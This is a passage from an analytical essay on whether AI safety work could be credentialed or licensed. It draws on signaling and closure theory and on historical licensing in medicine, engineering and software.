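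This goes too far as a general account. An interpretability researcher who doesn't know linear algebra will struggle to read the papers, no matter where the other researchers went to school. But an employer could test for that knowledge without requiring a degree. Collins's point about vocabulary also applies to AI safety, where an applicant who has never read LessWrong could sound less competent than one who has.

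Credential inflation makes more sense if a credential is partly a positional good, meaning its value depends on how few other people have it. The dissertation *Why does education pay off?* treats this as a separate explanation from productive skills and closure. A place in MATS helps an applicant stand out now, but if thousands of people had one, employers would probably ask for something else as well.

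Kim Weeden's 2002 work on American earnings broke closure into four mechanisms. An occupation can restrict the supply of workers, increase demand for its service, channel that demand toward its own members, or signal the quality of their work. A license for AI auditors would restrict supply. A law requiring annual audits would increase demand, and a rule that only members of one association could perform them would channel it. Signaling quality overlaps with Spence's theory, so closure may still give employers useful information. Closure also doesn't always hurt outsiders. Northwestern University's *New examination of occupational licensing contradicts decades of research* reports the sociologist Beth Redbird's argument that licensing makes entry easier for historically disadvantaged groups.

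### A screening example

An invented example shows how the same kind of rule can either certify competence or merely restrict entry. An institute has 1,000 applicants for jobs as model evaluators, and 200 of them are competent. All of them take an exam, which 90% of the competent applicants and 20% of the others pass. So 180 competent and 160 incompetent applicants pass, which means 53% of the 340 who pass are competent.

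The institute then requires a degree as well. In one version, the degree is unrelated to competence, and half of the competent passers and half of the other passers have it. In the other, 80% of the competent passers have it, compared with 40% of the rest.

| Screen | Competent people who get through | Others who get through | Share who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 180 | 160 | 53% |
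| Exam and unrelated degree | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Exam and informative degree | 144 | 64 | 69% |

Requiring the unrelated degree excludes half of the institute's competent candidates and does not help it judge the rest. Requiring the informative degree improves the pool but still excludes 36 competent people who passed the exam.

The result depends on the ratio of the competent applicants' pass rate to the others' pass rate. The applicant pool starts with one competent person for every four others. The exam's ratio is 90 to 20, or 4.5, which raises the odds to 1.125 to 1. The informative degree has a ratio of 2, which doubles those odds to 2.25 to 1, so 69% of the remaining candidates are competent. The unrelated degree has a ratio of 1, which does not change the odds. A second test that passed 80% of the competent candidates and 10% of the others would exclude 36 competent people, as many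 as the informative degree does, but 90% of the remaining candidates would be competent.

An employer may not mind using a useless rule. If the institute has 50 vacancies, 90 competent candidates are enough, and the rule cuts the number of people it has to interview from 340 to 170. The rule mostly harms the rejected candidates. The institute would notice the damage only if it needed, say, 150 competent evaluators. The half without the degree may also be quite unlike the half with it, and could include nearly everyone who couldn't afford to study, even though the rule seems to favor neither competent nor incompetent people.

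### How to tell certifying from restricting

Researchers don't know in advance which applicants are competent, so they have to look for the effects of a credential.

| Observation | If the credential certifies competence | If it mainly restricts entry |
|---|---|---|
| Later performance | Holders do better work than similar people without it | Both groups do equally good work |
| Supply | Mostly weak candidates leave | Capable candidates leave too |
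| Pay | Holders earn more because their work is better or buyers trust it more | Holders earn more because they have fewer competitors |
| Who is excluded | People who would have done the work badly | Capable people without the money, time or background to qualify |

Later performance is the most direct evidence of what a credential shows, but it is hard to collect for a license, because nobody may legally work without one, and easier for a voluntary certificate. Researchers can also compare people who just passed with people who just failed, if both groups go on to do similar work, or compare places that introduced a rule with places that didn't. To find out whether the course helped, they need to assess the same people before and after it.

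Pay is much weaker evidence, because wages should rise both when licensing restricts supply and when it makes workers more skilled, as a summary from the Cato Institute notes. Kleiner and Ham found that licensed workers earned more, but they couldn't tell why from their data.

New licensing laws often exempt people who already do the work. If their pay also rises, the new training can't be the reason. Customers may now trust the whole occupation more, but then they should buy more of the service. If they buy less at a higher price, restricted entry is the more likely explanation. For AI audits, researchers would need a comparison with a place that had no licensing requirement, since demand may be growing anyway.

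### Content validity and predictive validity

A test has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the knowledge the job requires. It has predictive validity, which psychologists often call criterion-related validity, if people with higher scores later do the job better. A driving theory test probably has good content validity because it asks about road signs and right of way. To establish its predictive validity, someone would have to check whether high scorers have fewer accidents.

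Licensing exams rely on content validity, according to Kleiner and Ham, who found little or no published research as of 2004 on whether exam results predict performance at work. One reason is that the exams aim to measure whether a person is competent enough to practice, not to rank people by how well they will do. This is a fair defense of a basic exam. An evaluator who can't recognize dangerous biological information shouldn't handle it, and that is clear without a long study of job performance. But the same argument doesn't justify a high pass mark well, because people who score 85% may do the job no better than people who score 70%.

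Even content validity would be hard to establish for a general AI safety exam, because examiners can't take a fair sample of a field whose boundaries are in dispute. An exam for one narrow task, such as testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, would be easier to write.

### Why AI safety is hard to certify

To measure predictive validity, researchers also need to know who did the job well, and success in AI safety is often a harm that didn't happen. If an evaluator approves a model and no disaster follows, the evaluation may have been excellent or the model may have been harmless. Suppose that one model in 100 is dangerous. An evaluator who approves every model without looking has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 models without a mistake, so a good record of that length is very weak evidence of skill.

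Examiners could avoid some of this by building models with hidden faults and asking candidates to find them. They would then know the right answer and wouldn't have to wait for an accident. But candidates might learn to find planted faults without getting better at finding faults that nobody intended.

Methods also change within months. A study that followed new evaluators for two years might show that an exam had predicted success with tools nobody uses anymore. An expiring certificate would help with outdated knowledge, but frequent renewal favors people whose employers pay for it. Examiners could concentrate on skills that last longer, such as experimental design and statistics. Many university courses already test those, so a new credential would have to offer something those courses don't.

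### When AI supplies the judgment

AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which makes it less clear whose competence an exam should measure. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that credentials certify human judgment because such judgment used to be scarce, and that it no longer is. AI can rank job applications, draft a diagnosis or certify a compliance report at almost no cost. The law may still require a licensed person to approve the result, even though that person did little of the thinking. Prices then stay high because few people are licensed, even as the cost of the work collapses.

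AI tools may stop some signals from meeting Spence's condition. A good forum post or take-home test could impress an AI safety employer because a weak candidate found it hard to produce. If AI makes such work equally easy for everyone, the work no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones. An employer can supervise candidates and take away their AI tools, but then the test measures a way of working that the job may not involve.

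It still matters whether people can work without the tools. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants did better on a skill-building task with AI help but lost the advantage when they worked alone. Lovett argues that checking AI output takes deep knowledge, which people may stop acquiring if AI takes over the junior work that used to teach it. Lovett predicts the decline of whole professions, which nobody has yet observed. The prediction assumes that AI still needs human oversight, which may become less true as the systems improve.

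The main reply to Lovén is that someone must still answer for the result. A developer can't discipline a model for approving a dangerous release the way a professional body can strike off an auditor. Lovén partly accepts this and proposes credentials that would make their holders strictly liable for AI-produced work they sign, meaning they would be responsible even if they had been careful. Another proposal is to certify people for particular AI-assisted workflows, much as pilots need a separate rating for some types of aircraft.

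The reply is right about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the responsible person needs to be an expert. An insurance company can pay damages without understanding the model. A credential for the signer is worth having only if the signer can find errors that the AI missed and is free to refuse to sign. Lovén's argument leaves room for such a credential, since Lovén argues that "competent-looking judgment" has become abundant and verification is now scarce. The argument is a stronger objection to exams that test whether people can produce a plausible safety report. An exam for checkers could give candidates an AI-written evaluation containing a serious mistake, let them use the tools they would have at work, and see whether they approve it.

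## Historical cases: medicine and engineering

Doctors and engineers in the United States both went from open entry to state licensing, though most engineers still work without a license. Their histories can show the order of events and how one step made another possible, but not what would have happened otherwise, for example if the weak medical schools had stayed open. They are also a biased sample, because historians mostly study licensing campaigns that succeeded, and occupations that never got licensing may have had the same advantages.

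Economists can recover part of the missing comparison when a rule affects some places more than others, as they have done for the closure of medical schools. The evidence on the early engineering laws is thinner and consists mostly of dates and stated motives.

### Medicine before the Flexner Report

For much of the nineteenth century, almost anyone in the United States could practice medicine. Several states had early licensing laws, but most had repealed or stopped enforcing them by about 1850. Regular doctors still bled their patients and dosed them with mercury, and they couldn't show that they did better than competing herbalists and homeopaths. Many voters saw a license as a favor to one sect. The American Medical Association (AMA), founded in 1847, wanted longer training but had no power over medical schools.

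Many of those schools were businesses owned by their teachers, who lived on student fees and so had little reason to turn away anyone who could pay. Henry Pritchett, president of the Carnegie Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with teaching, complained about this commercialization in the introduction to Flexner's *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910).

States began to license doctors again in the 1870s. In 1877 Illinois gave its board the power to reject diplomas from bad schools, and in 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia law under which the state board had rejected a practicing doctor's diploma. By 1900 nearly every state had some kind of licensing law, but many boards accepted almost any diploma, so graduates of bad schools could still get a license.

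By then there was also more medical knowledge worth testing. Doctors knew that germs caused many diseases, and from the 1890s could treat diphtheria with an antitoxin. Teaching this required laboratories and hospital wards, which a school that relied on fees could hardly afford.

In 1904 the AMA set up a Council on Medical Education, which inspected and graded medical schools. The council encouraged the Carnegie Foundation to do its own study, because an outside study would look less like doctors attacking their competitors. The foundation's trustees authorized it in November 1908. Abraham Flexner, an educator without a medical degree, visited all 155 schools in the United States and Canada and recommended keeping 31.

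State boards could effectively close a medical school by refusing to examine its graduates, a power Flexner himself lacked. More and more boards refused graduates of the schools that the AMA's council graded lowest, and schools soon lost their students once those students could no longer become doctors. The number of American medical schools was already falling, from about 160 around 1905 to about 130 in 1910, and it reached about 85 in 1920. Flexner probably sped up a decline that rising costs and stricter boards had started.

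### Fewer doctors and fewer deaths

Science had perhaps made medical training worth certifying, and the boards may have protected patients from untrained practitioners. Or established doctors may have used the boards to get rid of competitors and raise their own incomes. Schools would close and doctors would become scarcer in either case, so the difference should show up in what happened to patients.

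Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, tried to measure how the closures affected the numbers of physicians and deaths from 1900 to 1930. They scored each county's exposure to the closures. The score rose as schools closed, and rose more if those schools were nearby and had trained many doctors. They then checked whether these numbers changed more in counties with high scores than in counties with low ones. This method, difference-in-differences, allows for permanent differences between counties, but it assumes that without the closures the numbers would have changed in step across all counties.

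*Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that about 90% of medical graduates settled within 200 miles of their school. For the average county, the closed schools within that distance had trained 3.8% of the country's medical graduates. Each percentage point of that share was associated with about 0.6% fewer physicians per person, so the average county lost about 2.3% of its physicians. The loss was larger among young physicians, reaching 10% by 1930.

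| Estimated effect of closures | 2023 version, schools within 200 miles | 2025 version, schools within 300 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians per person | −2.3% | −4% |
| Infant mortality | −4.2% | −8% |
| Other mortality | −3% (all ages) | −4% (excluding infants) |

The fall in deaths suggests that the closures did more than protect doctors' incomes. If the doctors whom the closed schools would have trained had been as good as the rest, deaths should have stayed the same or risen. Clay and colleagues suggest that the closures reduced the supply of poorly trained doctors, although they infer this from death rates rather than from observing doctors at work.

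The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate for infants nearly doubled between the two versions. Cities were also cleaning up their water and milk in these years, and if counties near the closed schools did this sooner, the estimates would attribute the resulting drop in deaths to the closures. An 8% fall in infant deaths is also large for 4% fewer doctors. Either the missing doctors must have done a lot of harm, or the remaining ones must have improved as well.

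Death rates also don't show what patients paid or who went without a doctor. In the 2023 version, the number of practical nurses, who had less training than professional nurses, grew faster in counties more exposed to closures. Clay and colleagues interpret these practical nurses as substitutes for physicians, so some patients may have replaced a bad doctor with someone cheaper whom the medical license didn't cover.

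### The Black medical schools

Seven medical schools for Black students were open in 1910. Flexner recommended keeping Howard, in Washington, and Meharry, in Nashville. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* quotes his judgment that the other five were "in no position to make any contribution of value" to Black health. All five had closed by 1923.

Flexner may have been right about the Black medical schools' buildings and teaching. But because most white schools didn't admit Black students, a rule that sent white applicants to better schools left Black applicants with only two schools in the country. 29% of the Southern Black physicians in a 1906 directory had attended schools that closed within a few years (Spokesman-Recorder, 2024). As late as 1968, Black students made up only 2% of American medical enrollment, according to *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell,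 Corral and colleagues, 2020).

Flexner also wanted Black doctors to concentrate on hygiene and avoid surgery and specialist work, according to *Trends in Medical School Applications and Acceptances From Historically Black Colleges*. *Revisiting black medical school extinctions in the Flexner era* (2012) traces the idea of a limited role to the Black schools themselves. This complicates the charge that Flexner was personally racist, but applicants still had nowhere else to go.

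The number of doctors lost to the closures is hard to estimate. The five schools together produced about 30 graduates a year. Campbell and colleagues assumed that the schools would have stayed open and grown to as many as 100 graduates a year each. They estimated between 10,587 and 35,315 extra graduates by 2019, depending on the growth rate and on whether all five schools survived or only the two still operating in 1912.

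Even the lower growth rate, 0.9 more graduates each year, looks too high. The calculation applies it to each closed school, but it is the combined growth of Howard and Meharry, from about 100 graduates in 1930 to 181 in 2019. Halving the rate would reduce the lowest estimate to about 6,200. The schools also had serious problems before Flexner arrived. Seven other schools had already closed or merged, and enrollment began falling in 1906 as medical schools started to require a high school diploma. Still, a few thousand doctors would have mattered a great deal to patients whom many white doctors and hospitals turned away.

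The medical license seems to have certified competence and also shut out a group of people, some of whom would have made good doctors. An AI safety credential could do the same if only a few programs in Berkeley and London offered the training. A government should find out who can get into those programs before making the credential compulsory.

### Wyoming's water maps

Wyoming passed the first engineering license law in 1907 in response to inaccurate maps. Clarence Johnston had become state engineer in 1903, when developers were rushing to claim water for irrigation. The claims required maps of streams, canals and reservoirs, and many came from people who didn't know how to survey. *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes how the errors made it difficult for Johnston's staff to supervise the state's water. Johnston and several colleagues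 wrote the bill that became the law.

Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, gives bad mining permits as the trigger instead. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, agree with NSPE that the trigger involved water. Luna also reports that Johnston noticed a change in the maps after the law passed. This is weak evidence because he had written the law, but his office used the maps and could tell good ones from bad. A government institute that runs its own tests of AI models could similarly judge outside evaluators.

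The American Society of Civil Engineers supported the Wyoming law but at first otherwise resisted state licensing, according to Hur and colleagues. In 1910 it changed course and issued a model law. Many civil engineering associations came to support licensing because they wanted a say in which parts of their work the states would regulate. Louisiana passed a licensing law in 1908, and Florida and Illinois followed in 1915. By 1950 every state had one.

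Disasters sped up the licensing of engineers in at least two states. The St. Francis Dam in California failed in March 1928 and killed more than 432 people, according to Rogers's *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure*. California created a registration board for civil engineers the next year. In 1937 a gas explosion killed nearly 300 students and teachers at a school in New London, Texas, and the legislature created what is now the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. But about 40 states already had licensing laws by 1937, so disasters can't explain most of them.

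The licensing laws also didn't match the causes of the disasters very well. William Mulholland, the self-taught engineer behind the St. Francis Dam, was famous and would probably have got a license easily. The lack of outside review was a more direct failure. Cougar News reports that an exemption for cities had kept state officials from reviewing the dam, and that California later removed the exemption. Texas required gas companies to add a smell to natural gas so that people would notice leaks, which probably did more to prevent another explosion like the one in New London than registering engineers did.

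For decades, states licensed engineers without a consistent test of competence. In 1950 some boards gave only oral exams, and people with training in logic could answer many of the written questions without knowing engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The first national exam on engineering fundamentals came in 1965. Candidates usually take it around graduation, then take a harder national exam on professional practice after about four years of work. It took until 1984 for all the boards to use both exams.

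The current exams do turn people away. In the year to September 2025, between 59% and 71% of first-time candidates passed the five civil engineering versions of the practice exam, according to *Squared* (2026), the yearly statistics of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). Candidates with four years of experience have the highest pass rate, and those with more experience do worse. This may be because weaker candidates take longer to pass, but the exam may also reward recent study more than skill at work, which would be a problem for an exam meant to certify working engineers.

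### Refusing to seal a design

A licensed engineer who puts a personal seal on a finished plan takes responsibility for its accuracy and completeness, as NCEES explains. Only licensed engineers may sign, seal and submit plans to a public authority for approval, according to the trade magazine EC&M.

An engineer who thinks a bridge design is unsafe can stop the project by refusing to seal the design, because the client can't get it approved without a seal. The client can look for another engineer, but that engineer would be risking a license too. AI evaluators can only advise, so they can't stop a project this way.

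Bracken, writing for Florida's licensing board, warns that a license doesn't guarantee competent work and that engineers without one aren't necessarily less qualified. But an engineer's seal gives the board someone it can punish. NSPE argues in *Licensure Exemptions*, a position statement last revised in November 2023, that somebody in the decision chain should have a duty to safety that overrides everything else.

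### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers never need a license. From early on, the licensing laws exempted many engineers at large companies such as General Electric. This industrial exemption seems to have been the concession that got the laws passed. According to Hur and colleagues, employers largely opposed strict regulation but would accept licensing if they could use unlicensed engineers for most tasks. Engineering schools came to control entry for everyone else. ASEE Prism's *Becoming an Engineer* (2019) calls the degree the expected minimum credential for entering the profession.

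State boards counted 1,021,124 engineering licenses in 2025, but this total counts people licensed in several states more than once. About 538,000 of the licenses belonged to residents of the state that issued them. NSPE estimates that about 28% of American engineers are licensed. Even that may be too high, because some license holders have retired or moved into management. Civil engineering is by far the most regulated branch, but only 31% of civil engineers had a license in the 2012 survey data that Hur and colleagues use. The share among electrical and industrial engineers was 9%.

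The exemption drew criticism after September 13, 2018, when gas explosions and fires in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts killed one person and damaged many homes. A crew replacing pipes had disconnected an old main that still held the pressure sensors, so the system kept pushing in more gas. The gas company's field engineer had no license, and no state law required a licensed engineer to prepare or review the plans.

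Massachusetts ended its exemption for gas work on December 31 of that year. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, then wrote to the governors of the 31 states with similar exemptions, asking them to remove the exemptions (NTSB, 2019). An official pointed out in CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* that every state requires a license to cut hair. A bill in Congress would also have ended the exemption for gas pipelines, but its sponsor dropped that part to win votes from both parties.

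Hamilton (2019), in *NSPE's Work Continues on Pipeline Safety*, lists the industry's two objections: there weren't enough licensed engineers, and an outsider with a license might know less about a gas system than the company's own staff. Hamilton replies that companies could help those staff get licensed. This answers the second objection fairly well, but licensing staff would take time to fix a shortage, and licensed employees would still report to company managers.

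Engineers disagree about mandatory licensing. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which speaks for license holders, wants everyone in charge of safety-related engineering to have a license. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, many of whose members work in industry, opposed this requirement. It saw no additional benefit to the public, though it would reconsider if engineers could transfer licenses between states more easily (ASME 2014).

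A licensed reviewer might well have noticed the sensors in Massachusetts. But the NTSB also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require overpressure protection that no single mistake could defeat. Such protection seems the better safeguard, because it works even when the reviewer misses something.

### Five conditions

Medicine and the licensed part of engineering met five conditions. Exempt engineers have one of these, settled knowledge, but mostly lack the other four. Two cases can't prove that a profession needs all five, but the conditions help identify which parts of AI safety might support a license.

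| Condition | Doctors in the 1920s | Engineers who seal designs | Exempt engineers in industry | AI safety workers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled knowledge | Enough to teach and test | Yes | Yes, except for very new products | No |
| Identifiable client | The patient | Whoever commissions the design | Rarely anyone but the employer | Only for some jobs |
| Individual responsibility | The treating doctor | The engineer whose seal is on the plan | Mostly the company | Very little |
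| State backing | A license to practice | A license for certain tasks | No license needed | Public money and testing, without a license |
| Independence from employers | High, since most worked for themselves | Some, through the right to refuse a seal | Low | Low in companies, mixed elsewhere |

AI safety doesn't fully meet any of the five. It is probably furthest from having settled knowledge, since evaluators' methods are still changing and a poor test result is hard to interpret. A board that licensed evaluators now would have to choose among disputed methods, as a medical board in 1850 would have had to choose between bleeding and homeopathy.

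Outside evaluators and auditors have an identifiable client, but most of the people at risk from a dangerous model are not party to the contract. Engineers who design bridges have the same problem, so their licensing rules give them duties to the public as well as to the client. An AI auditor's contract may contain no such duty to the public.

Individual responsibility in AI safety is weak because teams do most of the work and nobody certifies the result with a professional seal. An evaluator who approves a dangerous model might lose a job or a reputation, but has no license to lose and could start at another company the next month.

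AI safety has partial state backing. The British and American governments fund testing institutes but don't restrict the evaluation of AI models to people with a particular qualification.

Evaluators are least independent inside AI companies, but those elsewhere also depend on developers for access or answer to politicians. A license alone wouldn't change this. The National Society of Professional Engineers cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after non-engineers overruled engineers who had the expertise but no power to stop the launch.

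If a government proposed a license, AI companies might well ask for an industrial exemption. They could accept licensing for outside auditors on the condition that their own staff didn't need it. The law would then not cover the people who test a model first and know it best, which is the same gap that Massachusetts had before 2018.

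## Historical cases: software and cybersecurity

Software development is the closest precedent for AI safety. Most programmers work for an employer, their tools change every few years, and many good ones lack the expected degree. Since the 1960s, professional bodies and state boards have offered them general certificates and licenses, but none has become a normal job requirement.

### Hiring chess players

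In 1956 IBM advertised for programmers in newspapers and *Scientific American*. It asked for no fixed qualifications and suggested that people who enjoyed chess, music or mathematics might do well. IBM got seven replies, according to Ensmenger's *Building Castles in the Air* (2011). Two came from novices, one of whom turned out to be interested only in chess. The other five came from experienced programmers whom IBM lured from competitors, which did not ease the overall shortage.

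Employers tested applicants for aptitude because nobody could say what made a good programmer and universities had no computer science departments yet. By 1962 about 80% of businesses gave aptitude tests when hiring programmers, and half of those used IBM's, according to The Computer Boys' *Programmer aptitude?*, a web page accompanying Ensmenger's history of programmers. Many of the tests relied on logic puzzles and mathematical trivia, and by the late 1960s they had become something of a joke. Employers kept using them because they had no better way to sort through many applications.

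In a comment on that page, one programmer recalls taking the IBM test more than twenty times in the early 1970s, always with the same questions, and getting very good at it. Another commenter was a file clerk with a high school diploma whose employer offered the test to its staff in 1978. The clerk came fourth out of 278, got one of the trainee places and was still working in computing forty years later. These are anecdotes, but a cheap test can let in people who could never have afforded a degree. An AI safety employer who used one would need to change the questions often so that applicants couldn't improve their scores just by retaking it.

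### The first certificate

In 1962 an association of machine accountants, soon renamed the Data Processing Management Association (DPMA), announced a Certificate in Data Processing. Many of its members came from accounting and wanted something like an accountant's qualification. Candidates needed three years' experience and certain college courses, though the DPMA waived the course requirement until after the 1965 exam. In the first year 687 of 1,048 candidates passed. By the end of 1965 almost 7,000 people had taken the exam, State Farm and Prudential had recognized the certificate, and the city of Milwaukee was using it to set pay grades.

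Then the DPMA started to enforce the course requirement, and applications fell by more than 85%. The courses were not advanced, but many working programmers thought subjects such as managerial accounting were irrelevant, or had no realistic way to study them. The DPMA relaxed the rule and got almost 3,000 applications for the 1968 exam. In 1970 it announced that candidates would soon need a bachelor's degree. The head of a Tennessee chapter, who did not have one, complained that this excluded about a third of the chapter.

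Keeping the standard low didn't work either. Employers complained that the exam tested familiarity with data processing, not skill at programming, and few rewarded people for passing it. In Spence's terms, the pay premium was too small to attract able candidates. Applicants increasingly came from the bottom of the labor market and hoped the certificate would make up for missing education or experience. An employer who noticed this could reasonably have counted the certificate against an applicant.

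The DPMA also had a rival in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which was led mostly by academics. The ACM wanted a profession built on the theory of algorithms, while businesses wanted people who could deliver a payroll program on time. In 1966 ACM leaders objected to the word "professional" in the DPMA's exam literature, and the DPMA removed it. Neither group convinced employers that it could identify competent programmers. AI safety has a similar division between alignment researchers and commercial auditors, and each camp may not value the other's certificates.

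### Texas issues licenses

The next serious attempt used the law. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a distinct branch of engineering. Only licensed engineers could use an engineering title without restriction, but "software engineer" was already a common job title, and the board feared that the old rules would create hardship for businesses. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed 1999), by the board's former executive director, describes the new route to a license.

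There was no licensing exam for software engineers yet, so the Texas board relied on experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 with a degree from an accredited engineering program) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012) reports that Texas licensed Don Bagert first and then more than 60 others by experience.

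How the rules classified software work had little to do with how much harm an error could cause. Writing software to control a power system counted as engineering, but writing software for a bank usually didn't, even if a mistake could cost thousands of people their savings. The bank's programmer was free to do the work but not to call it software engineering. The industrial exemption covered most employees as long as they didn't call themselves engineers outside the company, a practice Speed called "title abstinence," so the license mattered mostly to consultants.

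Four years later, two professors in Houston wrote about the results in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*. They had been skeptical from the start, and had worried that universities would freeze their courses to win accreditation. They found practically no effect, good or bad, though they did rename their software engineering course "software construction." No student had asked them about licensing, and graduates at Texas software companies told them it was basically invisible there. This evidence is informal, but it is more convincing because the professors had predicted harm and reported none.

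### The ACM walks out

The ACM and another large society, the IEEE Computer Society, had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. Their projects included a code of ethics, a curriculum and a guide to the field's "body of knowledge", meaning what every practitioner should know. Then the Texas board asked them to help define the standard for a licensing exam. The ACM appointed an advisory panel in March 1999, and in May its Council voted to oppose licensing, which it considered premature and unlikely to make software more reliable.

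*Not Now, Not Like This*, the Council's defense of that vote, reports that the Texas board's representatives, when asked, told the panel they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. The panel agreed that no available test could do this. An architect's plans can be checked against a building code, but programmers had no such code and barely had the vocabulary to discuss whether a program was structurally sound.

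Some panelists wanted the ACM to help with licensing anyway, because they expected states to license software engineers with or without it. Some of them also hoped that licensing would push the field to mature. The majority worried that the ACM's name would mislead people into thinking experts already knew how to make software safe.

The ACM then tried to keep working on the body of knowledge without working on the license. This was difficult because a list of what every software engineer must know is close to an exam syllabus. In June 2000 the ACM Council decided that the joint committee's efforts toward licensing were misguided and withdrew from the committee. White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, add that the ACM still wanted computing to become a profession and thought it could do so without a license. An AI safety society that publishes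 a model curriculum could end up in the same position if a government makes the curriculum an entry requirement.

Both sides of the licensing debate had something to gain. *Not Now, Not Like This* suggests that bodies funded by engineers' license fees saw software as a growth area at a time when traditional engineering was attracting fewer people. The ACM represented many computer scientists who had no engineering degree and would have struggled to qualify for a license.

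### Knight and Leveson's objections

The ACM had also asked John Knight and Nancy Leveson to lead a task force on safety-critical software, the kind that flies aircraft or runs medical implants. Its members included a specialist in certifying aircraft software, a vice president of a medical device company, a lawyer who was also an expert in software testing, and an ethicist. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) reports the task force's unanimous conclusion that the existing engineering license would be neither practical nor effective for people who write such software.

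Many of the practical problems came from the exams. Every candidate had to pass an eight-hour test of engineering fundamentals, including chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and studying for it would take time away from computer science. Software couldn't have its own section of that test until at least 100 accredited departments taught the subject, and Knight and Leveson knew of none. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam. They had also switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates sued over subjective grading, and it is hard to test judgment about a dangerous system with questions that have only one correct answer.

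It was also unclear who would need the license. A large system has designers, coders, testers, managers and people who configure purchased software. Knight and Leveson asked whether a person using a spreadsheet was practicing software engineering. They also note that on a construction project only the person who authorizes the design needs a license, which weakens this objection. A state could have applied the same rule to software, though that person would have been responsible for a lot of code written by others.

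On public protection, the best argument from opponents of licensing is that the law would have exempted nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software, since they were employees of companies or the government. The exam would not have tested the special skills that safety-critical systems require, because the IEEE committee writing the body of knowledge had deliberately left them out. With programmers in short supply, no state would have accepted an exam that failed a large share of them, so the pass mark would have had to be low. In most states the license reads only "Professional Engineer", which leaves each holder to judge which work is beyond them.

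Knight and Leveson thought voluntary certification had most of the same faults as licensing. It would also need objective exam questions, and it could succeed only if most practitioners and employers accepted it. They doubted that employers would care about a test of minimal competence, except perhaps when filling junior jobs.

Their last objection was that licensing could expose programmers to malpractice claims. American courts had refused to hear such claims, partly because programming wasn't a licensed profession with standards to judge programmers against. Licensed programmers might need insurance, which cost up to $50,000 a year in some professions, and insurers would reward whatever practices did well in front of juries. Over time, lawyers and insurers might decide what counted as good software engineering.

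An injured patient might welcome the same change, because it would make somebody accountable. But a court can't fairly judge a programmer against standards that don't exist yet. The same would be true of an AI evaluator sued today for missing a danger.

Knight and Leveson wanted other measures considered instead, such as better education, regulation, pressure from insurers, and independent inspection of the software itself.

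### The case for licensing

Supporters thought these critics were asking for too much. Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, pointed out that people value degrees and proofs of correctness even though these, like licenses, don't guarantee anything. Medical licensing hasn't eliminated bad doctors, but it improves a patient's odds of getting a good one. Frailey also expected licensing to force the field to write down what it knew, and thought accepted standards would protect customers and help careful practitioners defend themselves in court.

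Frailey also made the political argument that legislatures could license software engineers whether or not computing experts liked it, so the experts had better help write the rules. In one state, the senate had voted to let trade schools award engineering degrees after hearing mainly from a trade school lobbyist, and the bill failed only in the other chamber. This seems a good reason to advise a licensing board, but it gives little reason to think the board's license will work.

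David Parnas, a computer scientist and licensed engineer, has argued for more than two decades that software engineers should be licensed. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, says that traditional professions have an authority that certifies competent people and disciplines bad ones, as well as "demand-side legislation", which reserves certain services and products for licensed people. Texas had created such an authority for software but very little demand-side legislation.

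### The exam with 81 candidates

The effort continued after the ACM withdrew. In the late 2000s the National Society of Professional Engineers, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board formed a consortium to get a national software exam. NCEES, the council that runs the engineering exams, agreed after ten state boards backed the idea. By then universities had accredited software engineering programs, which removed one of Knight and Leveson's objections.

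The consortium took content validity seriously. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes the survey behind the exam, which asked software professionals how important 186 activities and kinds of knowledge were for protecting the public. Respondents rated 152 of them highly enough to count as validated. On average, respondents would have given safety, security and privacy about 10% of the exam, and the committee raised this to 14%. But only 323 people completed the survey, about 7% of those with working email addresses.

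Laplante and colleagues expected ten states to require licenses for some software engineers once the exam existed, and the other states to follow. The trade magazine C+S Engineer cited an IEEE Computer Society survey in which two-thirds of software engineers working in industry supported a licensing exam.

The software exam opened in April 2013, and only 81 people took it in its first five yearly sittings, according to NCEES. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two sittings in a row. In February 2018 the NCEES board decided to stop offering the software exam after April 2019.

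One explanation is that hardly anyone legally needed to pass the exam. Tim Miller, who directed the exams at NCEES, says in NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) that it is hard to attract candidates if state boards aren't regulating the work. Wittliff wrote before the first sitting that the consortium did not aim to change the licensing exemptions for industry, so most of the engineers it hoped to attract could keep working without a license.

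The fundamentals exam was another obstacle. Miller noted that few people with software engineering degrees were taking it, though a license required it. Aaron Collins, a member of the IEEE-USA licensing committee, agrees that many competent software engineers have backgrounds that don't prepare them for it. Collins recommends the computer engineering exam to those who can pass the fundamentals, since it covers some of the same software topics.

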